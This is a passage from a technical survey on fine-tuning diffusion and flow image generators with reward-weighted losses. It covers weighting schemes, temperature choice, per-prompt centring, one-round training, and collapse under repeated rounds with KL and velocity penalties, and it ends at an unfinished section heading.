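Video scorers follow the same designs. VideoReward is a Bradley–Terry model, and UnifiedReward-Flex judges pairs of videos as well as images. On two video benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that VideoReward agreed with people 73.1% and 63.4% of the time, while their own judge agreed 82.5% and 72.0% of the time. *RewardVerse* (2026) tests its video judge against human ratings on 16 separate aspects of quality, which gives a developer more detail than one overall verdict.

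People are still better than reward models at spotting specific defects. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests nine video reward models on pairs of videos that deliberately differ in one way, such as fewer sampling steps or a weaker generator. People picked the better video in 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the defect, and outscored the best model on every defect. With only 45 rated pairs per defect, two of these gaps were within the margin of error. The models did worst when a video reused frames, so they might give high weights to videos that stutter or freeze.

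Overall preference is much less clear-cut. When raters in the same project compared videos from three generators, two raters agreed only 59.4% of the time. A single reward for "the better video" therefore averages the preferences of people who often disagree, and a more accurate scorer wouldn't change that.

### Weighting functions

The simplest weight is the reward itself, w = r. This makes sense when r estimates the probability that a person would call the image good, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. The model then learns the distribution

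π_ref(x_0 | c) · P(good | x_0, c) / P(good | c)

By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the reference model's images given that a person would call them good.

Raw Bradley–Terry scores make poor weights because their zero point is arbitrary. Images from FLUX.1-dev have an average PickScore of 22.7, so a one-point lead, which implies a clear preference, raises the weight by only about 4%. HPSv3 scores can also be negative; the average for Stable Diffusion 2.0 is −0.24.

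The exponential weight exp(r/λ), which leads to the reward-tilted distribution π*, avoids both problems: it is always positive, and the arbitrary constant cancels.

Filtered fine-tuning gives weight 1 to images that score at least a cutoff C and weight 0 to the rest. The model learns the reference distribution restricted to the images that pass, in their original proportions. If the scorer greatly overrates an image, the damage is limited because no weight can exceed 1. Rejected images also take up no training time.

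The advantage itself can also be the weight. About half the images then get negative weights, which the theory behind weighted regression doesn't cover. Setting negative weights to zero gives a softer version of the threshold, in which images count more the further they are above average.

### Centring within each prompt

Without centring, prompts whose images generally score well dominate the loss. Suppose two images for an easy prompt score 7 and 8, and two for a hard prompt score 3 and 4. The better image leads by one point in both cases, but exponential weights at λ = 1 give the easy prompt 98% of the total weight. Raw rewards give it 68%, and a threshold of 6 gives it 100%.

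This happens with real scorers too. In the benchmark by Ma, Shui and colleagues, images from Stable Diffusion XL score an average of 8.85 on product prompts and 7.53 on design prompts. At λ = 1, a typical product image would get almost four times the weight of a typical design image. Since scores for different prompts aren't comparable, this gap may not reflect any difference in quality.

With exponential weights, the remedy is to divide by the normaliser Z(c), estimated from the G images generated for the same prompt:

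w_i = G · exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ)

Every prompt's weights now average 1. In the example, both prompts get weights of 0.54 and 1.46. Black and colleagues normalised this way, and also chose a separate threshold for each prompt so that they kept the same share of images for every prompt.

Normalising rewards within each prompt requires several images per prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 1.5 million prompts, where tracking an average for each one was impractical, so they used the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch instead. This can stabilise policy gradient training, the method they used. It doesn't help with exponential weights, because subtracting the same number from every reward in the batch leaves the balance between easy and hard prompts unchanged.

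Centring discards absolute quality. If all the images for a prompt are failures, their weights still average 1, and training favours the least bad ones. With a reward of 0 or 1, this is fairly harmless because all the failures get equal weight. With a learned reward, small and possibly meaningless differences between failures determine the weights. Some prompts do produce only failures, as when Stable Diffusion never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike" in tests by Black and colleagues. When the reward has a meaningful zero, a reasonable safeguard would be to skip prompts whose group of images falls below a minimum score.

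### Temperature and effective sample size

A lower temperature favours high-reward images more strongly, but leaves fewer images that contribute much to training. The effective sample size measures this cost:

N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size, N_eff = (Σw)²/Σw², comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each image contributes an independent gradient g with variance v, the weighted average Σwg/Σw has variance v · Σw²/(Σw)², or v/N_eff. Ten images with an effective sample size of 2 therefore give a gradient as noisy as the average over two equally weighted images.

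The table shows what different weightings do to four images with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose plain average is 1.5.

| Weighting | Share of each image | Effective samples | Weighted average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r/λ), λ = 10 | 21%, 24%, 26%, 29% | 3.95 | 1.62 |
| exp(r/λ), λ = 3 | 14%, 20%, 28%, 38% | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Raw reward | 0%, 17%, 33%, 50% | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| exp(r/λ), λ = 1 | 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% | 2.09 | 2.49 |
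| Threshold at 2 | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| exp(r/λ), λ = 0.25 | 0%, 0%, 2%, 98% | 1.04 | 2.98 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 raises the average reward by half a point and halves the effective sample size. At λ = 0.25, the other three images get almost no weight.

In larger groups, if a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, exponential weights raise the average reward by s²/λ and reduce the effective sample size to a fraction exp(−s²/λ²) of the group. At λ = 2s, the average rises by half a standard deviation and the effective fraction is 78%. At λ = s, the average rises by one standard deviation and the fraction is 37%. At λ = s/2, the average rises by two standard deviations but the fraction is only 1.8%, so a group of 24 images is too small for weighting that strong.

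A threshold that keeps the best 37% of images has the same effective share as exponential weights with λ = s and raises the average by almost the same amount, 1.02 standard deviations. But it moves the model further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 1 instead of 0.5. Exponential weights are therefore better if the aim is to stay close to the reference model, but the choice hardly matters if the main constraint is the number of images.

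Errors in the reward model reduce the real gain from weighting. Suppose half of the variance in the scores for a prompt is error, unrelated to true quality. Then only half of the apparent rise in reward is real, whatever the temperature, but the effective sample size falls as much as if all of it were. In practice, the reward model's errors are also likely to be largest at the highest scores, because training has pushed the images toward them. Low temperatures are therefore riskier than in this example.

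### Setting the temperature

The formula suggests choosing λ relative to the spread of the rewards. *FlowAWR* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets λ to the standard deviation of the rewards in the current collection of generated images. It generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts at a time. It shifts the regression target instead of weighting the loss, but calculates the shift from the same normalised exponential weights.

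The rule is fairly cautious because the standard deviation of the whole collection includes differences between prompts, which usually makes it larger than the spread within one prompt. If the variance between prompts equals the variance within them, λ is 1.41 times the within-prompt spread and the effective share is 61% instead of 37%.

The evidence for the adaptive rule is thin. Fu and colleagues compared it with two fixed temperatures, 0.01 and 0.001, on a reward for rendering text accurately, and the rule ended with a higher reward. But this reward has a maximum of 1, and at λ = 0.01 a sample that scores 0.1 higher than another gets 22,000 times the weight. The experiment shows that these two temperatures were too low, but it doesn't test whether the rule beats a sensible fixed value.

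Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt keeps the strength of the tilt equal across prompts. But when the images in a group are nearly identical, dividing by a tiny spread turns noise into large weights. For rule-based rewards, Fu and colleagues divide by the spread within each group but put a lower limit on the divisor. They also clip the exponents to between −5 and 5, which still lets one image outweigh another by 22,000 to 1.

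A fixed temperature has a different problem, because the strength of the tilt then depends on how widely the scores are spread. *HPSv3++* reports that the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, as the generated images became more alike. At λ = 1, the bell-curve formula puts the effective share at 32% at the start and 51% at the end, so the tilt weakens as training goes on. This could usefully slow later training, but *HPSv3++* treats it as a flaw and trains its scorer to spread scores more widely in later stages, from 1.23 to 2.67. With that scorer and λ still at 1, the effective share would fall from 22% to less than 0.1%.

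A temperature tuned for one reward model can therefore be useless for another, and even rescaling the same reward changes the weights. Fu and colleagues divide PickScore by 26 when combining it with other rewards, so at λ = 1 an image with a one-point lead in the original score gets only 4% more weight.

The same problem complicates a comparison by Black and colleagues, who found that exponential weights and a threshold performed about equally well. Their threshold kept the best 10% of images, which raises the average reward by about 1.75 standard deviations if rewards follow a bell curve. Their exponential weights used λ = 5, apparently without rescaling the rewards. If so, an image that scores one point higher on the 1-to-10 aesthetic scale gets only 22% more weight. The team preferred the threshold because it was simpler and needed less computation, but the experiment doesn't show which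 function is better at equal strength.

We can also choose the effective sample size and solve for λ. The effective sample size never falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the right value for each batch. For normally distributed rewards, a target of a third of the group would give a λ close to s. Unlike setting λ from the standard deviation, this method also accounts for a single outlier.

If λ is far too high, all the weights are close to 1, so a model training on its own samples learns to imitate itself, which uses computing time and changes little. If λ is far too low, each prompt contributes one image. The gradient may still look normal because it averages over many prompts, but the model learns to produce a single image for each prompt, and any image that the scorer overrates gets almost all of its prompt's weight.

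### Weights without a reward model

Developers can also use people's judgements directly as weights, for example by giving images labelled good a weight of 1 and images labelled bad a weight of 0. An image's average weight over many labellers is the probability that a person calls it good, so the training target is the same as when the raw rewards from a perfect reward model are used as weights. But only labelled images can contribute, whereas a reward model can score as many new images as the developer wants.

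When people choose a favourite from several images, training on the favourite alone amounts to exponential weighting at λ = 1. The link is the Plackett–Luce model, which Liu and colleagues describe as the extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. It puts the probability that image i comes first at

exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

This probability is image i's share of the weight at λ = 1, so a person's choices give the right weights on average, without an estimate of r. In the example with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, people would choose the best image 64% of the time.

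When both images in a pair come from the reference model, training on the winners gives each image an average weight of twice its chance of beating another image from that model. This weight can't exceed 2, so one pass over the winners can at most double an image's probability. A developer who wants more than this small shift needs larger groups, repeated rounds or a reward model.

Public datasets don't quite meet the assumption that both images come from the reference model. The Pick-a-Pic images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of Stable Diffusion XL, at various guidance scales. Training a model on the winners moves it toward the output of this mix of models and settings, as well as toward what people like.

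A judge that only compares images can still give each one a reward. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses the win rate, the fraction of the other images for the same prompt that an image beats. Wang and colleagues do the same with nine images per prompt, which takes 36 comparisons. Without ties, win rates average one half for every prompt, so they are already centred. If the comparisons rank the nine images consistently, the standard deviation of their win rates is 0.32, a natural starting value for λ.

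*Pref-GRPO* argues that win rates are more robust than scores because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, while scores for similar images may differ only slightly. The wider spread can't be the whole explanation, because the method then divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in scale. Ranking limits the influence of outliers, and a judge that sees both images might be more accurate. But ranking discards the size of the differences, so nine nearly identical images can receive the same set of weights as nine very different ones. Letting the judge declare ties would reduce this problem.

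DPO doesn't need scores or weights. Neither does Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Liu and colleagues also describe and which uses good/bad labels instead of pairs. Both methods also learn from the rejected images, whereas any non-negative weighting either ignores those images or trains the model to imitate them weakly.

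## Training once on a fixed set of images

The simplest way to use the reward-weighted loss is to generate a set of images, score them, train on them and stop. Lee and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2023. Their experiment is still a useful example because they measured what each part of the procedure contributed.

### Building the reward model

The team combined 25 objects with 9 colours, 6 numbers and 8 backgrounds to make about 2,700 prompts, then generated 6 or 60 images per prompt, depending on the category. Two people labelled the images good or bad. About 23,000 of the 27,528 images went into training and the rest into validation.

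The reward model is small. A two-layer network maps CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt to a number between 0 and 1. The team trained it to predict the labels and added a second task, prompt classification. If a labeller approves a picture for "a red dog", the label gives no information about how the same picture should score for "a green dog". So for each approved image, a program swapped colours, objects, numbers or places to make wrong prompts, and the reward model had to identify the original prompt c_i among them:

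P(c_i | x_0) = exp( r(x_0, c_i) / T ) / Σ_j exp( r(x_0, c_j) / T )

The training loss is the squared error on the labels plus 0.5 times −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the original prompt. With T = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, the original prompt can be at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as a wrong one. The classification loss therefore never gets close to zero and keeps pushing the scores of right and wrong prompts apart.

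The reward model predicted raters' preferences better than CLIP's similarity score did. Prompt classification improved its accuracy on familiar prompts and on prompts with new objects, where accuracy reached about 80%. Accuracy fell when the team halved the number of images per prompt.

### The weighted loss and the pretraining loss

The image generator then trained on the sum of two denoising losses:

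L_total(θ) = E_model[ r(x_0, c) · L(θ; x_0, c) ] + γ · E_pre[ L(θ; x_0, c) ]

E_model averages over generated images, including the labelled ones and another 16,000 that only the reward model scored. E_pre averages over 625,000 captioned images from LAION, a collection of web images used in pretraining. γ sets the strength of this second term.

*Diffusion Controller* (2026) describes the weighted term as heuristic and contrasts it with the exponential weights of Uehara and colleagues. "Heuristic" seems a little harsh, because weighting by the raw reward has a clear target when the reward estimates the probability of a "good" label. But it does limit how much one round of training can change the model. People approved 34.4% of the images for counting prompts, so training toward the approved images can make any one of them at most 2.9 times as likely.

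The weights also aren't centred within each prompt. If the reward model is accurate, an average image for a colour prompt gets about twice the weight of one for a counting prompt, so the prompts that most need improvement have the least influence per image.

Training took 10,000 updates on four GPUs. Each update used 256 generated images and 256 LAION images, so training used each generated image about 65 times and each LAION image about four times. A network can start to memorise generated images repeated this often, and the team added the pretraining loss to counter this kind of overfitting.

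In theory, the pretraining loss should have almost no effect on the prompts being improved. The ideal prediction for a prompt depends only on the training images for that prompt, and LAION probably has few captions like "five white dogs in the city". The loss still helps because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so keeping it good at ordinary captions also limits damage to its outputs for other prompts.

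### What the training achieved

Raters compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the original for each of 120 prompts, half of which used objects absent from the labelled data. Nine raters judged each comparison, and in 50% of comparisons at least seven of them said the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. For objects in the labelled data, the gain was largest on counting, where the fine-tuned model received 69% of the votes and the original 12%. The split was 59% to 10% for colours and 53% to 14% for backgrounds.

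Image quality fell slightly. At least seven raters preferred the original in 15% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 10%, a difference of only six prompts. For familiar objects, the average vote on quality favoured the fine-tuned model, although votes varied widely. The team also noticed oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and less variety among images for the same prompt. They suspect that similar oversaturated images had scored well in the training set because they had asked labellers mainly whether images matched the prompt.

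The loss of quality is clearer in the Fréchet inception distance (FID), an automatic measure that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. The generated images here are for captions from the MS-COCO collection.

| Training data | FID | Average reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
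| Labelled and machine-scored images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| Both, plus the pretraining loss | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Adding the machine-scored images raised the reward and reduced the rise in FID, which is a strong argument for fitting a reward model even when human labels are available. Adding the pretraining loss reduced the rise further without lowering the reward. Together, the two additions removed more than three-quarters of the rise. The rewards in the last column come from the same reward model that supplied the weights, so the human comparison is better evidence that prompt matching improved.

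A developer can also use the reward model without fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest scores. In 46% of comparisons, at least seven raters thought these matched the prompt better than four random images, and quality didn't suffer. Compared with the selected images, the fine-tuned model won on prompt matching by 20% to 10% but lost on quality by 3% to 20%. Selection takes four times as much computation for each image kept, but it lets a developer check with little computation whether a reward model is useful before training on it.

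### Later evidence on the pretraining loss

According to *DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024), the developers of DPOK, a policy gradient method, suggested that Lee and colleagues' quality problems might have come from training on a fixed dataset. But Chen, Byun and colleagues' own speech experiments show that fresh samples aren't enough to prevent damage. They trained the speech generator WaveGrad 2 with reward-weighted regression, drawing new samples throughout and using no other penalty. Its predicted quality on a five-point scale fell from 2.90 to 2.18, and its word error rate rose from 1.5 to 8.9.

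Chen and colleagues then tried a policy gradient that subtracts the denoising loss from the reward, and quality rose to 3.65. A policy gradient without this penalty reached only 2.69, so the penalty seems to matter a great deal. However, they computed the denoising loss on generated audio, so the result doesn't directly test a loss on pretraining data.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, come closer to such a test by combining a policy gradient with the ordinary denoising loss on real or previously generated videos. They argue against the usual KL penalty because it compares the new model with the reference model on the new model's own noisy samples. As training moves these samples away from the reference model's training data, the reference model's predictions become unreliable, and the penalty can stay small while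 the videos get worse. A denoising loss on fixed data avoids this because its targets don't depend on either model's predictions.

The team tested the method on two sizes of the video generator Cosmos2.5, with two rewards, generating videos from text or from an image. In all eight settings, raters preferred its videos to those from FlowGRPO, a policy gradient method with a KL penalty, by 4 to 13 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because FlowGRPO also used classifier-free guidance in training. The team's proof that the optimum is a reward-tilted distribution doesn't quite cover the algorithm they ran, which omits the exponential transformation of the reward that the proof requires. Still, the results support Lee and colleagues' original choice, and generating the regularisation data in advance makes that choice possible when the pretraining data aren't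 available.

### Giving the model the reward as a label

A developer can give the network a quality label for each training image, instead of weighting the loss, and then request a good image. *HIVE* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on image editing, where the input is a picture and an instruction such as "change the plant color to blue".

The team first trained Stable Diffusion on 1.45 million automatically generated editing examples. Annotators then ranked five edits for each of about 3,600 picture–instruction pairs. Many sets were impossible to rank sensibly, for example because every edit ignored the instruction, so the team used only 1,412 sets to train and validate a Bradley–Terry reward model. This model then scored each of the original training examples once.

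The weighted version multiplies each example's denoising loss by exp(r/λ), without normalising for each prompt. Where the data contain only one edit for a given picture and instruction, the weight can only give examples with good edits more influence on training. It can't shift probability between alternative edits, so any benefit has to carry over between examples through the shared parameters.

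The label version works as follows:

1. Sort the training examples by reward and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Add a sentence to each instruction, from "The image quality is one out of five" to "five out of five".
3. Train with the ordinary, unweighted denoising loss.
4. Add the "five out of five" sentence to every instruction when generating.

An ideal network trained this way would learn a separate distribution for each label. The distribution for the top label is the training distribution restricted to the best fifth of examples. Filtered fine-tuning with the same cutoff has the same target, but here the network also learns from the other four-fifths how to edit images and how bad edits differ from good ones.

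The groups are based on scores across the whole dataset, so an instruction whose edits all score badly never appears with the top label. To produce a good edit for that instruction, the network has to generalize from other instructions.

Raters had no clear preference between the two versions. The label version did slightly better on automatic measures, so the team used it in their main experiments. In a user study with 1,000 instructions, the label version received about 25% more votes than the same model without human feedback. Absolute performance was still low. The success rate for instructions beginning with "add" rose from 23.5% to 28.7%.

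The form of the label mattered more than the choice between labels and weights. The version with five-level labels received 25.8% more votes than a version in which the team gave the network the raw score and requested the highest one. The team attributes this difference to overfitting, because few training examples have scores near the maximum, whereas a fifth have the top label.

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, extended the idea to seven rewards and 16 million images. They sorted each reward into equally filled bins and gave the network all seven bin numbers, s. To generate, they requested the top bins, s⁺, and used the bottom bins, s⁻, for guidance with strength ω:

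v = v_θ(x_t, t, c, s⁺) + ω · ( v_θ(x_t, t, c, s⁺) − v_θ(x_t, t, c, s⁻) )

This lets a user change the balance between rewards after training, which isn't possible with weights. In a version that also used machine-written captions, lowering the requested aesthetic level from 1 to 0.625 raised the GenEval score from 68 to 75.

Most of the experiments trained models from scratch, but one is close to the one-round procedure. The team trained a model for 450,000 steps without reward labels, then for another 50,000 with them. It scored 56 on GenEval and 0.88 on ImageReward. A model trained entirely without reward labels scored 52 and 0.52, and one trained with them throughout scored 57 and 1.06. ImageReward was one of the seven reward labels, so GenEval is the more independent measure.

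Training with labels still requires choosing rewards carefully. A model trained with only the aesthetic label scored 33 on GenEval. Dufour and colleagues prove that an ideal network preserves the full variety of the training data, but only on average over all reward levels. A user who always requests the top level sees a much narrower selection. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), by the same team, tests the labels on a smaller dataset. They raised GenEval by 5 points, but a simple image augmentation called CutMix helped more.

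### What a fixed dataset cannot do

The theorem on weighted losses implies that training can only redistribute probability over the images in the dataset. This limit is severe when the model rarely succeeds. If a model gets a prompt right 1% of the time, a set of 60 images for that prompt has a 55% chance of containing no correct image, and a set of six has a 94% chance. If the set has no correct image, no choice of weights can favor one for that prompt.

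Real networks can do somewhat better because they generalise between prompts. Lee and colleagues' model got better at generating tigers and wolves after training on other objects. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that human feedback didn't help when all the original model's outputs had the same fault. Their image-editing model also rarely succeeded at "zoom in". They attribute this to a data generator that couldn't produce suitable examples.

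Sampling again during training doesn't necessarily solve this. In an example from *DiffExp* (2025), a model was supposed to draw a bicycle, but none of its samples contained one. Reward training changed the style of the images without adding the bicycle. The paper makes sampling more varied, for instance by randomly changing the emphasis on phrases in the prompt. Another option is to add good examples from a different source.

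A fixed dataset also provides no feedback on the updated model. If training makes colours too saturated, the new images are never scored, and the weights on the training images stay the same. Repeated rounds address this by sampling from the updated model, but they also give it more opportunities to exploit errors in the reward model. With a fixed dataset, those errors can only affect images already in the dataset, and a developer can inspect the most heavily weighted ones before training.

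### When one round is enough

One round makes most sense when human judgements are the main expense. Lee and colleagues needed more than 27,000 labels, and for a second round they would have had to either collect new labels or trust a reward model on images unlike its training images.

The same applies to slow reward models. Dufour and colleagues used 369 GPU-hours to score 16 million images with seven rewards, and 238 of those hours went to one reward based on answering questions about the image. They could reuse these scores throughout training, whereas a method that keeps generating new images has to keep scoring them.

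Reusing images also saves computation on sampling. Generating an image with 10 guided steps takes 20 network evaluations. If training uses the image 65 times, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, sampling takes about a third of an evaluation per use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues chose their methods partly for this reason. Ordinary fine-tuning already took them more than two days, and they expected a method that generated images at every update to take several times as long.

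The recipe also suits problems where good examples come from a separate search. *Self-supervised diffusion model fine-tuning for costate initialization using Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2025) applies it to a model that proposes starting values for trajectory optimisation. Like Lee and colleagues' loss, its loss combines a reward-weighted term on new solutions with an unweighted term on examples from the original training set. A formula supplies the reward, so there is no reward model to train. *Gradient-Informed Monte Carlo Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2025) uses only the reward-weighted term.

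## Training in repeated rounds without losing diversity

A model that generates new images after each round of training can learn from kinds of image that it rarely produced at the start. The loop has four steps:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with the current model.
2. Score the images and convert the scores to weights, normalised within each prompt.
3. Train on these images with the reward-weighted denoising loss.
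4. Discard the images and repeat with the updated model.

The training step can take thousands of updates or just one. Fan and colleagues keep drawing new images from the current model throughout training, and call this loop online reward-weighted conditional flow matching (ORW-CFM).

Training in repeated rounds can change a model a great deal without relying on a handful of images. Suppose the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve and the developer wants to raise their average by three standard deviations. Doing this in one round requires λ to be a third of a standard deviation, which reduces the effective sample size to about one in 8,000 images. Three rounds with λ equal to one standard deviation lead to the same distribution, with an effective sample size of 37% of the images in each round.

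### Why the loop collapses

According to the theorem on weighted losses, one ideal round turns a sampling distribution q into w · q / Z. In the next round, the model's new output takes the place of q. Theorem 2 of Fan and colleagues follows by induction. Write q_0 for the original distribution and Z_n for the average weight in round n. If n rounds have produced

q_n = w^n · q_0 / (Z_1 · … · Z_n)

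then one more round gives

q_{n+1} = w · q_n / Z_{n+1} = w^{n+1} · q_0 / (Z_1 · … · Z_{n+1})

After N rounds, the distribution is therefore q_0 multiplied by w^N and renormalised. With exponential weights, w^N = exp(N r/λ), so N rounds at temperature λ give the same result as one round at λ/N.

Lemma 1 in the same paper gives the limit. For any two images a and b,

q_N(a) / q_N(b) = ( w(a) / w(b) )^N · q_0(a) / q_0(b)

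If image b has the highest weight, w(a)/w(b) is below 1 for every other image a. The N-th power of this ratio goes to zero as N grows, so every other image loses its probability to b. Normalising the weights within each prompt doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies w(a) and w(b) by the same factor.

Suppose a model produces two types of image for a prompt. The common type has a 90% share and a reward of 0, the rare type has a 10% share and a reward of 1, and λ = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the better type by e:

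| Ideal rounds | Share of the better type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.96% |

For λ = 1, the better type makes up 23% of the reward-tilted distribution π*. The loop reaches this target after one round and moves past it in later rounds.

The lemma assumes a single best image. The published proof also treats images as a discrete set; for continuous data, it needs the weights to be continuous near the maximum and clearly lower elsewhere. When several images tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions, so the better type in the example keeps all its variety. But learned reward models almost never produce exact ties, and repeated rounds amplify even meaningless differences. At λ = 1, a reward lead of 0.01 increases an image's probability relative to its rival's by a factor of e after 100 rounds.

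This might explain why a generator of handwritten digits lost most of its variety when Fan and colleagues trained it, without a penalty, to produce only even numbers. The reward was a classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd", so any clear even digit should score close to 1. Small differences in the classifier's confidence are a likely cause of the loss, and so is chance. If a kind of image makes up 1% of the model's output for a prompt, and a round samples 24 images for that prompt, those images have a 79% chance of including none of that kind.

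The choice of weights also affects the speed of collapse. A fixed threshold gives weights of 0 and 1, so w^N = w and the ideal loop stops changing after one round. If the rule instead keeps the best 10% of each new batch, the cutoff rises as the model improves. Setting λ to the current standard deviation of the prompt's rewards can speed up collapse even more, because the standard deviation shrinks as the model concentrates. In the two-type example, this setting raises the better type's share from 10% to 76%, 97% and 99.99% over three rounds.

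### Fixed references and early stopping

Fan and colleagues show that each ideal round with exponential weights maximises

E[ r(x_0, c) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_{n−1} )

where π_{n−1} is the model from the previous round. The penalty starts again from zero after every round, so it limits how fast the model moves but not how far. Most of the remedies bring back a fixed reference in some form.

One option is to sample from the original model in every round. The target is then π*, however long training continues, and images with equal rewards keep their original proportions. But this is the fixed-dataset method with fresh samples, and it has the same limits.

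Another option is to sample from the current model but weight the images relative to the original model. If the current model has the distribution π_ref · exp(r/λ_n) / Z, the weight that leads to π* is exp(r/λ − r/λ_n), up to a constant. In practice, this means choosing a series of temperatures whose inverses add up to 1/λ. Ideally, five rounds at λ = 5 give the same result as one round at λ = 1, and the loop should stop after the fifth.

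Early stopping relies on the same relation. If every round were exact, stopping after N rounds would give the reward-tilted distribution for λ/N. Real rounds only go part of the way, so a developer can't tell from the number of rounds how far the model has moved. The developer has to measure reward and diversity on separate prompts and use the results to choose a checkpoint. Early stopping takes little extra compute and is always available, but it can only select from the checkpoints that training produces. If diversity falls too far before the reward becomes acceptable, no checkpoint will have enough of both.

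Mixing in samples from the original model, for the same prompts, gives a different kind of protection. If they make up a fraction κ of the total weight in each round, the ideal result is

q_{n+1} = (1 − κ) · w · q_n / Z_{n+1} + κ · q_0

Every kind of image then keeps at least κ times its original share. With κ = 0.2, the two-type example settles at 72% for the better type and 28% for the other. The unweighted losses used by Lee and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues work similarly where their data cover the prompts being improved.

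### Penalising changes in velocity

Adding a KL penalty toward the original model, with strength β, would stop the ideal loop at the right place. Each round would then maximise

E[ r(x_0, c) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_{n−1} ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The loop converges to the reward-tilted distribution for temperature β, and λ affects only how fast it converges. In the two-type example with λ = β = 1, the better type's share rises from 10% to 15%, 19% and 21% over the first three rounds, and settles at 23%.

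A diffusion model can't compute this KL divergence exactly, so Fan and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the new and the original velocity. They call the full method ORW-CFM-W2. Its loss is

E[ w(x_0, c) · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖² + α · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c) ‖² ]

The penalty requires one extra pass through the frozen original network. Its effect is easy to see at a single noisy sample x_t. Let w̄ be the average weight of the clean samples that could have produced x_t, and v_w the reward-weighted average velocity from the earlier derivation. The loss is lowest at

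v*(x_t, t, c) = ( w̄ · v_w + α · v_ref ) / ( w̄ + α )

The trained network should therefore predict a compromise between the two velocities. As the model moves away from the original, the pull toward v_ref grows, and the loop can stop when this pull balances the push from the reward.

The scale of the weights also matters in this formula. Fan and colleagues used α = 1 and λ = 10 in their Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, with raw CLIP scores that averaged 28.7 before training. If they didn't normalise the weights, a typical weight was exp(2.87), or about 18, and the original velocity counted for only about 5% of the compromise. Adding 10 points to every score would reduce this to about 2% without changing any preference. Normalising the weights within each prompt before choosing α prevents this.

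Two results connect the penalty to distances between distributions. First, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that, for the SDE sampler, the squared velocity difference with a particular weight on each noise level equals the KL divergence between complete sampling paths. This is at least as large as the KL divergence between the finished images. Practical versions use other weights and evaluate the velocities at artificially noised images, so their connection to KL divergence is looser.

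The other result, which gives ORW-CFM-W2 its name, concerns the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂. This is the square root of the smallest average squared distance between paired samples, over all ways of pairing each sample from one distribution with a sample from the other.

To bound it, start the fine-tuned and original ODE samplers from the same noise, and let x_t and y_t be their states at time t. The gap between them grows for two reasons: the networks predict different velocities at x_t, and the original network predicts different velocities at x_t and y_t. Assume that the original velocity changes by at most K times the distance between two points. As sampling moves from t = 1 to t = 0, the gap then grows at a rate of at most

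‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c) ‖ + K · ‖ x_t − y_t ‖

The gap starts at zero. Integrating this inequality limits the final gap to e^K times the integral of the first term. Squaring both sides, moving the square inside the integral (which can only make it larger) and averaging over the starting noise gives a bound on the average squared distance between the paired images. Since W₂² uses the best possible pairing, it can't be larger:

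W₂²( π_θ, π_ref ) ≤ e^{2K} · ∫ E[ ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c) ‖² ] dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

The integral is the penalty without α if noised images from the model have the same distribution as the states on its sampling paths. This is true of a perfectly trained network.

The factor e^{2K} makes the bound weak in practice. It is about 22,000 at K = 5, and K is probably large wherever a small change in x_t determines which of two kinds of image the model produces. The bound shows that the two output distributions converge as the velocity difference goes to zero, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of how far apart they are at a given penalty.

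Fan and colleagues also give a formula for the distribution after N penalised rounds. The formula subtracts the accumulated velocity differences from N r/λ. They derive it by assuming that a sample's probability falls exponentially with its loss. Minimising a regression loss doesn't imply this, so the formula is at best a heuristic for the direction of the effect.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) explains that a penalty on the true Wasserstein distance would preserve different properties from a KL penalty. Under a squared Wasserstein penalty, each original sample moves a short distance towards higher reward. This roughly preserves the share of each kind of image, but the samples may stop looking like real data. For example, if the reward is the brightness of a handwritten digit image, the background turns grey. A KL penalty keeps the background black because the original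 model never makes it grey, but it allows probability to move between very different digits. The squared velocity difference is related to both the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence, so keeping it very small limits both kinds of change.

### The trade-off in ORW-CFM-W2

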